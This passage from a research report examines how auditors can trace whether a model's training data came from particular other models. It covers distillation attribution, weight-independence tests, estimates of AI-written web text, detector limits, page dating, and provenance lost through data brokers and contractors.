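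*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that measures how closely the student's grammatical patterns match those of each candidate teacher. It then compares each match with how closely the other candidates match that same candidate. A model with an ordinary style resembles nearly every other model, so a close match with it means little. The method names a teacher only if one candidate stands out clearly, and otherwise names none.

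In text-only tests on students with up to 4 billion parameters, the method identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversation. When the real teacher was removed from the list of candidates, the method produced no false positives in either group. With only 19 students in each group, though, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%.

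The style also remained detectable after later training. Jang and colleagues tested 12 publicly released models that other groups had built from students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly through reinforcement learning, and traced all 12 to R1. On average, five prompts were enough to identify at least 10 of them. But further fine-tuning on another teacher's text can hide the original teacher, and Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it.

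### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who also has a checkpoint from before the suspected distillation can measure what changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and score them with

*f* = ℓ*ᵣ*(*y*) − ℓ*ₛ*(*y*)

where *y* is the candidate's answer, and ℓ*ᵣ* and ℓ*ₛ* are the average prediction errors per token of the earlier checkpoint and the student. The score is high if training made the student much better at predicting that candidate's text.

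Suppose an early checkpoint of Cedar has an error of 1.20 on Maple's answers and 0.80 on Ash's, and the finished Cedar has errors of 0.90 and 0.75. The error fell by 0.30 on Maple's answers and only 0.05 on Ash's, so Maple is the more likely teacher. The finished Cedar still predicts Ash's answers better, but it already did at the early checkpoint.

This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students in the main experiment, and from ten candidates for seven publicly released students. In a separate trial, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher, though the student had trained on nothing else since the earlier checkpoint. But when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of its released students. It was also right for only two of four students when a developer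 had told the teacher to write in an unusual format.

Deciding whether distillation happened at all was harder than picking the teacher from a list that was sure to include it. The method confirmed the teacher for 13 of the 19 students. It produced no false positives when the researchers had set its threshold using other students of the same teachers. When the teacher was unfamiliar, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases (26%). An auditor looking for an undisclosed teacher could easily be dealing with an unfamiliar one.

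Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, apply a similar comparison to single sentences of reasoning. They calculate how likely each sentence is under the teacher and under the student before and after distillation. If the teacher gives a sentence an average probability of 0.6 per token and the original student gives it 0.2, they attribute it to the teacher. If both give it about 0.5 and the distilled student gives it 0.7, distillation probably strengthened an existing tendency.

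The method was tried on three released student models, two of which had learned from DeepSeek-R1. On average, sentences of these two kinds made up more than 70% of the output. The method can show which parts of an answer resemble a known teacher's output, but only if the auditor already knows which model was the teacher. No independent record shows where each sentence came from, so the method's accuracy and false-accusation rate are unknown.

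### Testing for inherited weights

A model can also descend from another by inheriting its weights, as R1 did from V3-Base. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test for this by comparing the weights directly.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one should therefore have no reason to match unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the order. The test for shared starting weights pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether paired units have the same position more often than chance would allow.

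Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama 2's architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The test still clearly linked one model to Llama 2 after that model had trained on 750 billion more tokens. A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches the units first. The second test also works between different architectures but, unlike the first, doesn't give an exact p-value.

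For the ordering claim, the test is most useful for finding a base model that the developer didn't disclose, because a model that inherits weights is also shaped by the data those weights were trained on. The test can't show whose text a model learned from. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if they started from different random weights, even if the student learned entirely from the teacher's outputs.

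| Method | What the auditor needs | Models tested | Result | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | Watermark key, and the student's predictions or answers | Llama 1 trained on Llama 2's text | Detected a 5% share without the training text | Set by the chosen p-value |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Text from the student and candidates | GPT-2 with five possible teachers | About 50–70% correct | No rate given, and the method always names a candidate |
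| Jang and colleagues | Text from the student and candidates | Two groups of 19 students, and 12 released models | 18 and 15 of 19, and all 12 | 0 of 19 in each group |
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint | 19 students and seven released models | Confirmed 13 of 19 and six of seven | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher |
| Liu and colleagues | Token probabilities from the teacher and from the student before and after | Three released students | Labels sentences | No rate, because the method assumes a known teacher |
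| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 21 models | Found all 69 related pairs | Set by the chosen p-value |

### Can these methods tell versions apart?

Whether Cedar's chemistry training data was allowed depended on whether "maple-latest" meant Maple 1 or a preview of Maple 2. An auditor who found Maple's style in Cedar's outputs would still not know which version had generated the data.

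No published experiment seems to have trained students on successive versions of one model and reported how often a method picks the right version. Jang and colleagues came closest. They added close relatives of the true teacher to the candidates and found that this "sharply reduces exact attribution". They also warn that successive releases may produce text too similar to tell apart. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributes students only to model families. It correctly linked two students of GPT models to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

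Successive versions of a model write somewhat differently. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues trained classifiers on models' answers. Given one answer from the 70-billion-parameter version of either Llama 3.1 or Llama 3.3, a classifier identified the right model 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among eight models from different families, a classifier was right 81.4% of the time. If errors were independent and equally common for the two Llama versions, a majority vote over 101 answers from the same model would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

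But that experiment tested the models themselves, and students don't copy their teachers perfectly. Modarres and colleagues could also distinguish three students from their teachers, with accuracies between 75% and 99.6%. The larger differences between Maple and Cedar could easily hide the small ones between Maple 1 and Maple 2.

Radioactivity could avoid this problem if every version had its own watermark key. Desyatirikov's experiments suggest that several Claude models share a key, in which case a positive test would point to Anthropic but not to a particular Claude model.

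The ordering claim also rules out training on the model's own text. Style can't reveal whether this happened, because Cedar writes in its own style whatever it trained on. Comparing Cedar with an earlier checkpoint doesn't solve this, because a model is on average better at predicting its own text than any other model is. So the score *f* for Cedar's own answers would be positive even if none of them had entered its corpus.

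### When two models learned from a third

Suppose two models, Ash and Cedar, were both trained on outputs from a third model, Maple. Cedar may then resemble Ash without having trained on Ash's outputs. If the auditor's list of candidate teachers includes Ash but not Maple, a method that picks the closest match could wrongly identify Ash as Cedar's teacher.

This problem already affects real models. Rawat and colleagues looked for possible teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, and found the closest matches in two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. OpenAI may have trained on text from these models, but the tests also suggest that both may have learned from OpenAI's o1, which could have taught GPT-OSS as well. o1 ranked low, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The researchers also had no suitable earlier checkpoint and used GPT-2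 XL instead, so they call the result highly uncertain.

Release dates can sometimes narrow the possibilities. Rawat and colleagues found that R1 was the best match for the finished QwQ-32B. Alibaba released a preview of QwQ in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released the finished QwQ in March. R1 could therefore have been its teacher. If DeepSeek had released R1 in April, the match would have looked more like shared ancestry. Even then, R1 could still have been the teacher, because DeepSeek had used an internal version before releasing it.

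### Models that give another model's name

Chatbots sometimes misidentify themselves. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek-V3 often called itself ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek deliberately trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and many articles about ChatGPT by people, and V3 could have picked up the name from these. The stray OpenAI answers in V3-Base's pretraining data could also have had this effect.

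A developer can also easily change the name a model gives itself, by training it on a few examples or putting the name in its instructions, so a model that names itself correctly could still have learned from another model's outputs. "ChatGPT" refers to a product that has run on many models, so the name doesn't identify a generation. Even a precise version number could come from an article about that version.

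An unexpected name can still help date the training data. If Cedar mentions Birch unprompted, some of Cedar's training data probably dates from after people began calling that model Birch. An auditor could compare that date with the date the developer claims to have finalized the corpus.

### Does a single document leave a trace?

Removing one item from a large training set may have no visible effect on what a model produces. WebWire's *When AI art has no author* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT built image generators from many small parts trained on different slices of the data. They could measure how removing an image from the training data would change the output, without retraining, by switching off every part that had trained on it.

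Researchers trained 24 image generators on datasets ranging from 256 to more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, they recorded the largest change that removing any one piece of data could cause. That change shrank steadily as the datasets grew. With enough data, they could often remove an image, or everything by one artist, without changing the picture. The pattern held when they retrained 1,282 small models from scratch, and when they kept the removed share of the data constant.

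Some coverage claimed more than the experiment showed. MIT News' *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* summarises a *Gizmodo* article as reporting that it is impossible to draw a direct link between a generator's output and an artist's work. Dai and Gifford tested particular kinds of image generator on datasets far smaller than commercial ones, and did not test language models. Language models can repeat passages word for word, especially ones that appear many times in the corpus, so some documents clearly affect some outputs.

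The general pattern could still hold for most text. It wouldn't conflict with radioactivity, because a large amount of text from one teacher can leave a clear trace even if no single document does. Sander and colleagues combined hundreds of thousands of predictions to find a pattern shared by thousands of documents, whereas Dai and Gifford looked at how one picture changed.

The ordering claim is about what the corpus contains, so a document's influence on the model doesn't matter. The forum answer that a test version of Cedar polished would break the rule even if removing it from the corpus changed nothing Cedar ever wrote. In that case, no study of Cedar's outputs could reveal that the answer was there.

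## How far can synthetic text be traced through web crawls?

An auditor is unlikely to be able to tell from a trained model that its corpus contained one forbidden document, so the auditor has to search the corpus for it. Much of a large corpus comes from web crawls, and crawled text usually has no credential, no watermark that the auditor can read and no record of who wrote it. The auditor has only the wording, the web address and perhaps a date. With these, the auditor can estimate how much of a crawl was written by AI, but can seldom show which model wrote a particular page.

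### How much of the web did AI write?

The simplest estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026. Pew's researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a free detector that uses style alone to score each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and counted pages that scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached that threshold. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

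The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, when hardly anyone was publishing AI-written text. Pew Research Center attributes most of these flags to error, because Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector from the same company, flagged far fewer of the early pages. Over 62,370 pages from seven snapshots, the two detectors agreed 96% of the time, but they would have agreed about 90% of the time if each had flagged pages at random at its actual rate. The kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, they agreed on slightly under half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

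Other studies give much higher figures. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them, and tested each page's longest paragraph with Pangram's commercial detector. Graphite, a marketing firm, counted only articles with a publication date. Its 2025 study, described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, tested 65,000 pages with a single detector and found that AI wrote about half of new articles. Its 2026 update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 pages and found almost the same share.

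The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), tested 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, then corrected the results for the detectors' errors.

| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 snapshot | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
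| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | Dated English articles published in early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 snapshot | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 snapshot | 33% |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. A snapshot of the web includes many pages that people wrote years ago, so its AI share is lower than the share among new pages. Articles are also the kind of page that marketers produce in bulk. The two figures of 35% match partly by coincidence, because one covers pages that were new in 2025 and the other covers everything dated since late 2022.

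The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages is harder to explain, since both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl snapshots a month apart. Correcting for detector errors explains little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector catches about 72% of AI-written English text, and if that held for Pew's sample, its 10% would become 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from choices about pages and thresholds. Visokay and colleagues dropped the 42% of pages with less than 500 characters of main text, and their threshold was evidently more sensitive, because it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022.

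A developer can therefore expect AI to have written between a tenth and a third of the pages in a recent English crawl.

### What gets through a filter

Suppose Cedar's developer runs the detector over a billion pages like those in Pew's July 2026 sample and deletes every page it flags. The detector flags 10% of all pages, including 1% of the human ones. Assume that it catches 90% of the AI pages. If *p* is the share of pages with AI text, then

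0.90*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.10

which makes *p* about 10.1%, or 101 million pages. The filter removes 91 million of these and misses 10 million. It also removes 9 million pages that people wrote. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others use less favourable assumptions.

| Assumptions | AI pages at the start | AI pages that pass | Human pages removed | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
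| 10% flagged, 90% of AI pages caught | 101 million | 10 million | 9 million | 1.1% |
| 10% flagged, 72% of AI pages caught | 127 million | 35 million | 9 million | 3.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues' rates for English pages | 328 million | 92 million | 30 million | 12.5% |

Detection is less accurate in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI-written text in these languages. It also flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, though nearly all such pages were presumably written by humans. A developer who used it to filter a multilingual corpus would lose much human writing and keep most of the AI text.

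Better detectors exist. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4.1, a newer commercial detector. They also asked general-purpose models who had written a text. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of fully AI-written documents. Out of 9,687 human documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Even so, a detector that misses 3% would miss 3 million of the 101 million AI pages. Finding no errors in 9,687 human documents is also compatible with a true error rate of 0.03%, which would mean wrongly flagging some 280,000 human pages in the billion.

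Checking a whole crawl is also expensive. At the prices Desai and colleagues give, checking a billion documents would cost about $376 million with Pangram 4.1 and $27 million with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Open Pangram is free, but a single copy would take about a year at the roughly 30 pages a second that Visokay and colleagues report.

Running a second detector on the texts that pass the first helps less than expected, because detectors tend to miss the same texts. On a standard set of AI-written English texts, Open Pangram missed 28%, and the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts Open Pangram had missed. About 10% of the texts escaped both, compared with about 4% if their errors had been independent. Detectors from different companies can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that, of 500 newspaper articles Pangram had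 classed as AI-written, GPTZero classed 108 as human.

The hardest pages to detect are those a person wrote and a model revised. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, however light the edit. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model they tested, recognised 81% of the revised documents, while one trained detector recognised only 48%. If a test version of Cedar had polished a journalist's article, including that article would break a rule that counts every edit, but a filter could easily miss it.

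Filtering reduces the amount of AI text, and a developer who has measured the detector's errors can give a fair estimate of how much remains, but can't use filtering to certify that none does. In the first example, the detector would have to miss fewer than one in 101 million AI pages for the expected number slipping through to be less than one.

Filtering also doesn't test the ordering claim, because the detector doesn't separate permitted AI text from forbidden AI text. It deletes text by Ash, the earlier model, even though Cedar's corpus is allowed to include it. It misses some text by Birch, the competitor's model, which is forbidden because Birch was unfinished when Cedar's training began. The 10 million AI pages that remain could all be permitted, but the detector can't show whether they are.

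### The dates on a web page

An auditor wouldn't need a detector if every page had a reliable date, because text written before a model's first output can't have come from that model. But Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. Pages with dates are also not typical of the rest.

A publication date can also mislead. Suppose a school posted a guide to chemical bonds in 2019, and a teacher had Birch rewrite it in June 2026. Common Crawl copied the page in July, and Cedar's developer used that copy for fine-tuning. The page still gives 2019 as its publication date, which would seem to rule out Birch as a source. The July crawl date is correct, but it shows only that the text existed by then. The relevant date is that of the June rewrite, but many sites never display when a page was revised.

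This kind of error has already affected research data. Desai and colleagues found that some web texts in their test sets, supposedly from before 2022, had AI-written summaries added at the end. Dates in the text can also mislead a detector's reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a document must be human-written because it mentioned a year before 2022. When it used this argument about human text that AI had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

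The best-known work on the subject, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite problem, in which training data was older than its label. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which version each language model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models were best at predicting versions from around mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions earlier than 2023, because web crawls had picked up old copies of the articles on other sites and the software meant to remove duplicates had missed many of them.

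Old text in a new crawl doesn't weaken the ordering claim. Missed duplicates are more worrying, because a developer who deletes a forbidden page may leave near-identical copies behind. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents in one cleaned dataset that differed only in their spacing.

Text that is newer than its label is a problem for researchers who build models of the past. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an attempt to train only on writing from before 1913. The developers filtered their largest source by each publication's main date. A journal founded in 1890 was dated by its first volume, so its volumes from the 1920s could pass the filter. Despite heavy filtering, the model knew about later events. Similarly, if a blog that started in 2019 and is still adding posts is dated by its first post, its newer posts could pass a date filter.

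Comparing crawl snapshots is a sounder way to date web text. If a paragraph from the school's guide also appears in a crawl from 2021, Birch can't have written it. If it first appears in July 2026, Birch may have. An auditor could test each paragraph separately to find pages that were partly rewritten. But the test can't clear human writing that no crawler copied in time, and it needs an old copy with a trustworthy date. Text is easier to date on sites that keep every revision, such as Wikipedia. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on nineteenth-century Polish, describes an earlier series of twelve models called TiMaGPT, whose developers reconstructed past versions of Wikipedia to enforce a different cutoff year for each model.

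### Text from a model with no release date

Even when a page's date is known exactly, it may be unclear which models existed on that date. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public GitHub repository. An internal model had written them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the model's name, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI gave no release date for it.

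Any crawler that visited the repository that week collected text from a model that was on no list of released models. An auditor who assumed that any AI-written page from 6 October came from a model on sale by then would have been wrong. OpenAI had said in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems. If this was the same model, it had been writing proofs for weeks before outsiders could read them.

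Suppose another developer began training on 1 November with these manuscripts in its corpus. If a generation means a training run, the manuscripts are allowed only if OpenAI had finished the model by then, which OpenAI knows but the other developer doesn't. If generations are defined by release, the manuscripts come from a model that has no place in the order yet.

This case is unusually easy because OpenAI disclosed that a model wrote the manuscripts, so a careful developer could exclude the repository. Copies are harder to exclude because the licence lets people reuse the text, and a proof that someone pastes into lecture notes may lose its label. The text has also changed since release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three within a day because of errors, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces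 719 novel mathematical proofs* says that it revised fourteen more. Crawlers that visited on 6 and 8 October could have saved different text from the same address. Unlike most websites, the repository keeps a history of these changes.

### Can style identify the model?

Where dates fail, an auditor might try to recognise the model from its writing. Desai and colleagues tested this by collecting stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, then asking five current models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, naming the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35% of texts from the other eight.

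Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The strongest detectors usually named an older model from the same company instead. This is the worst kind of mistake for the ordering claim, because it makes text from a forbidden new model look like text from a permitted old one. It may also be hard to avoid, because a detector needs examples of a model's writing to learn its style, and there may be none outside the company while the model is still in training.

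Detectors can get even the company wrong. The three strongest detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts by an earlier Kimi model to Moonshot. Desai and colleagues think K3 may have picked up Claude's style by training on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic has alleged of Moonshot's models. An auditor who trusted the attribution would ask Anthropic for logs of text that Moonshot's model wrote.

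Classifiers trained to identify which model family produced a text also lose accuracy as models change. *Who's Behind the Text?* trained one on the oldest of four versions in each of five model families. It identified the right family for 99.7% of new texts from those versions, 84.3% of texts from later versions, and 74.3% of texts from later versions on unfamiliar subjects. The task is harder still when a model has only lightly edited the text. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a classifier correctly identified which of four model families had polished an academic abstract about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

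Rewriting a text can remove most of the evidence of which model wrote it. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, had seven models write about financial risk, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and then had other models rewrite the passages. Guessing would identify the original model 14% of the time.

| What happened to the passage | Classifier named the original model |
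|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to hide its source | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Armstrong let the classifier decline to answer, using a method that should name a single model only when the evidence is clear. It still named a single wrong model for 41% of passages rewritten in the style of company filings. The rate was 86% for the model it handled worst. Training the classifier on rewritten examples brought its accuracy above 99%, but only for the kinds of rewriting included in its training. A separate test could still distinguish the rewritten passages from human ones almost perfectly, though the human texts were all extracts from company filings.

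Even a correct answer from Armstrong's classifier would leave out the model that did the rewriting, which the ordering claim also covers.

Some developers might also want to know a text's source to choose synthetic data that does less damage to the next model. Armstrong tried this over three rounds of retraining and found no clear advantage over ranking texts by how predictable they were. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage, and it did not test the value of using earlier models because the current model wrote all the candidate texts.

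### Archives from before 2022

Web text that a crawler saved before 2022 is the safest to train on. Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as their sample of an almost AI-free web. As a check, they ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the pages, and it flagged two.

That check could have missed text from the language models of the time. Some web pages already contained text generated by GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier version of Pangram did not detect text from two of OpenAI's older models, which continued a passage instead of answering questions. This hardly matters for the ordering claim, because any model whose text was on the web in 2021 was finished long before Cedar's training began in 2026, so its text is allowed. The archive also meets the stronger reading of the claim, since neither Birch nor Cedar existed in 2021.

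The crawler must have saved its copy of a page before 2022. A 2021 date on a page in a 2026 crawl isn't enough. The auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has altered the archive since, which a fingerprint logged today can't give. Comparing the archive with copies held by other people would help. Google's C4 dataset, for example, preserves cleaned text from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and many researchers have had their own copies for years.

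One drawback of relying on old archives is that they contain less text. *Dated Data* describes RefinedWeb, a cleaned dataset drawn from Common Crawl snapshots up to February 2023, as having about 5 trillion tokens. That is close to the amount Olmo 3 used for pretraining, but less than a sixth of the 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4. A version of RefinedWeb that stopped at the end of 2021 would be smaller. Developers who choose a much earlier cutoff have far less text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

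A more serious drawback is the archives' age. A model trained only on them would have no information about the past five years' news, laws, scientific results or programming tools. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language models get worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it was written. A developer would also discard much human writing, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contain no AI text.

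Adding recent pages only from sites with little AI text would recover some of this. Visokay and colleagues put the share at about 6% on American government and university sites in August 2026, compared with nearly 30% on .com sites. But at 6%, a million pages would still include about 60,000 written by AI, and nothing on those pages shows which model wrote them.

A developer could instead have an earlier model with final weights write about recent events, and log everything it produced. The developer would then know which model wrote the new text and how old that model was. But the earlier model would need a source for those events, most likely recent web pages of unknown authorship. If a generation means a training run, this would not break the rule about who wrote Cedar's corpus, but some of what Cedar learned could still have originated with a model that nobody can identify.

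## What is lost when data passes through brokers, contractors and resellers?

A developer that doesn't trust recent web pages can buy text instead, and can at least ask the seller who wrote it. But the seller may have bought the text from someone else, and a worker who used a chatbot to write it may lose their job by admitting this. If nobody recorded where a text came from when it was written, even a careful later buyer usually can't find out.

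### Who sells training data?

Developers buy data from several kinds of business:

- Publishers license archives of articles, books and journals.
- Some data brokers buy the rights to many archives and sell them as one bundle.
- Other data brokers, often called annotation firms, hire people to write example answers or to grade a model's answers.
- Resellers sell access to AI models that other companies run, and customers can use that access to generate training data.

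A publisher knows an article's publication date and byline, but it may not know whether the writer used a chatbot. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* makes this point in its title. A licensed archive of recent journalism therefore probably contains some AI-written text that the publisher can't identify.

When a developer commissions written work, there may be several companies between it and the writer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar platforms as middlemen that supply skilled workers to AI companies. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows one such worker, Katya. She found Mercor through an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles. Mercor hired her for a project whose managers called the customer only "the client".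 She wrote questions a chatbot user might ask, ideal answers, and lists of criteria for judging other answers. Other people then reviewed her work. Nobody told her whose model she was helping to train, and Mercor cancelled the project within days. If the client later wanted to know how she had written an answer, it would have to go through Mercor, where about 30,000 people work each week.

The annotation firm may not know who did the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts for AI-training jobs, so someone other than the worker the firm approved may be using the account.

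Public disclosures don't fill the gap, because the EU's training summaries require less detail about private datasets than about public ones.

### One answer, three sellers

Suppose that in July 2026 Cedar's developer wants chemistry answers for fine-tuning. An annotation firm pays a contractor to explain why ice floats. She pastes the question into a chat app, tidies the reply and submits it as her own work. The app belongs to a reseller that offers several models and happens to send her question to Birch. A reviewer at the annotation firm shortens the answer. The firm sells it along with 9,999 others to a broker, which adds some licensed textbooks and sells the bundle to Cedar's developer.

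| Fact about the answer | Contractor | Annotation firm | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model drafted it | Knows, but doesn't say | Doesn't know, and records "human" | Doesn't know, and passes on "expert-written" |
| The model was Birch | Knows only the app's name | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Date of writing | Knows | Records the day, passes on the month | Passes on only the date of the bundle |
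| Original question | Knows | Records it and passes it on | Passes it on |
| Reviewer's edits | Doesn't know | Records them, passes on only the final text | Doesn't know |
| Contractor's identity | Knows | Records it, keeps it private | Doesn't know |

Cedar's developer receives a question, an answer and the label "expert-written", so it counts the answer as allowed. But Birch generated the answer, which breaks the rule because Birch was still unfinished when Cedar's training began. The annotation firm and the broker reported what they believed. The reseller and Birch's developer may have records showing that the answer came from Birch, but neither knows that anyone sold it as training data.

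AI text in commissioned data may be riskier for the ordering claim than the same amount of AI text from an old web page. A contractor will probably use whatever chatbot is popular at the time, and developers often commission fine-tuning data after pretraining has begun, so the chatbot may well be newer than the rule allows.

Even when a dataset's creators keep good records, a later seller can drop them. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Their paper named both OpenAI models. But a broker could resell the same examples as "bilingual reasoning data", and the buyer would have no reason to suspect that one model wrote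 the answers and another translated them.

### How much paid human work do models write?

The best-known early estimate of AI use by crowd workers comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. They then trained a classifier to detect AI-written summaries, using human summaries from before ChatGPT and summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It rated 15 of the 46 at least 98% likely to be synthetic and 21 at least 50% likely, which gives their estimate of 33–46%.

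The researchers also logged workers' keystrokes and pasting. The 15 summaries that the classifier was most confident were machine-written all involved pasting, and it classed as human all five that workers had typed entirely in the answer box. This supports the estimate, but the sample was tiny, and the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. Chatbots can also summarise text easily, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of work.

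A larger follow-up tested whether buyers could prevent this. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, used the same task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. They then divided 720 workers among nine conditions. The estimated rate was 27.6% with no restrictions, and fell to 15.9% when they asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text indicated AI use, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

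More recent figures vary widely by platform. In a series of surveys with 250 responses in total, Xu and Malkin (2026), *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. A broker that doesn't name the platform therefore omits information the buyer needs.

Researchers who pay online workers for written answers often notice that some are AI-written, but they don't always remove them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected text this way. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI-written responses. The true share affected is probably higher, because the most experienced researchers reported them more often (60%). Among the 44, 25 had excluded such responses, but six had kept them without any special treatment. Training machine-learning models was one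 of the purposes for 38 of the 100 researchers, so some unlabelled AI text could reach a training corpus through an academic dataset.

For commercial annotation firms, the public evidence consists of reporting and leaked documents, which show that some contractors submit model-generated text but not how often. Futurism relays an *Inc.* investigation into work that Scale AI's contractors did for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents contained complaints about "spam" that included "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of the people who submitted spam were still paid.

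*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that dismissals for this happened "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The dismissals show that the firms enforce the rule, but not how many people break it without being caught.

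### What do buyers check?

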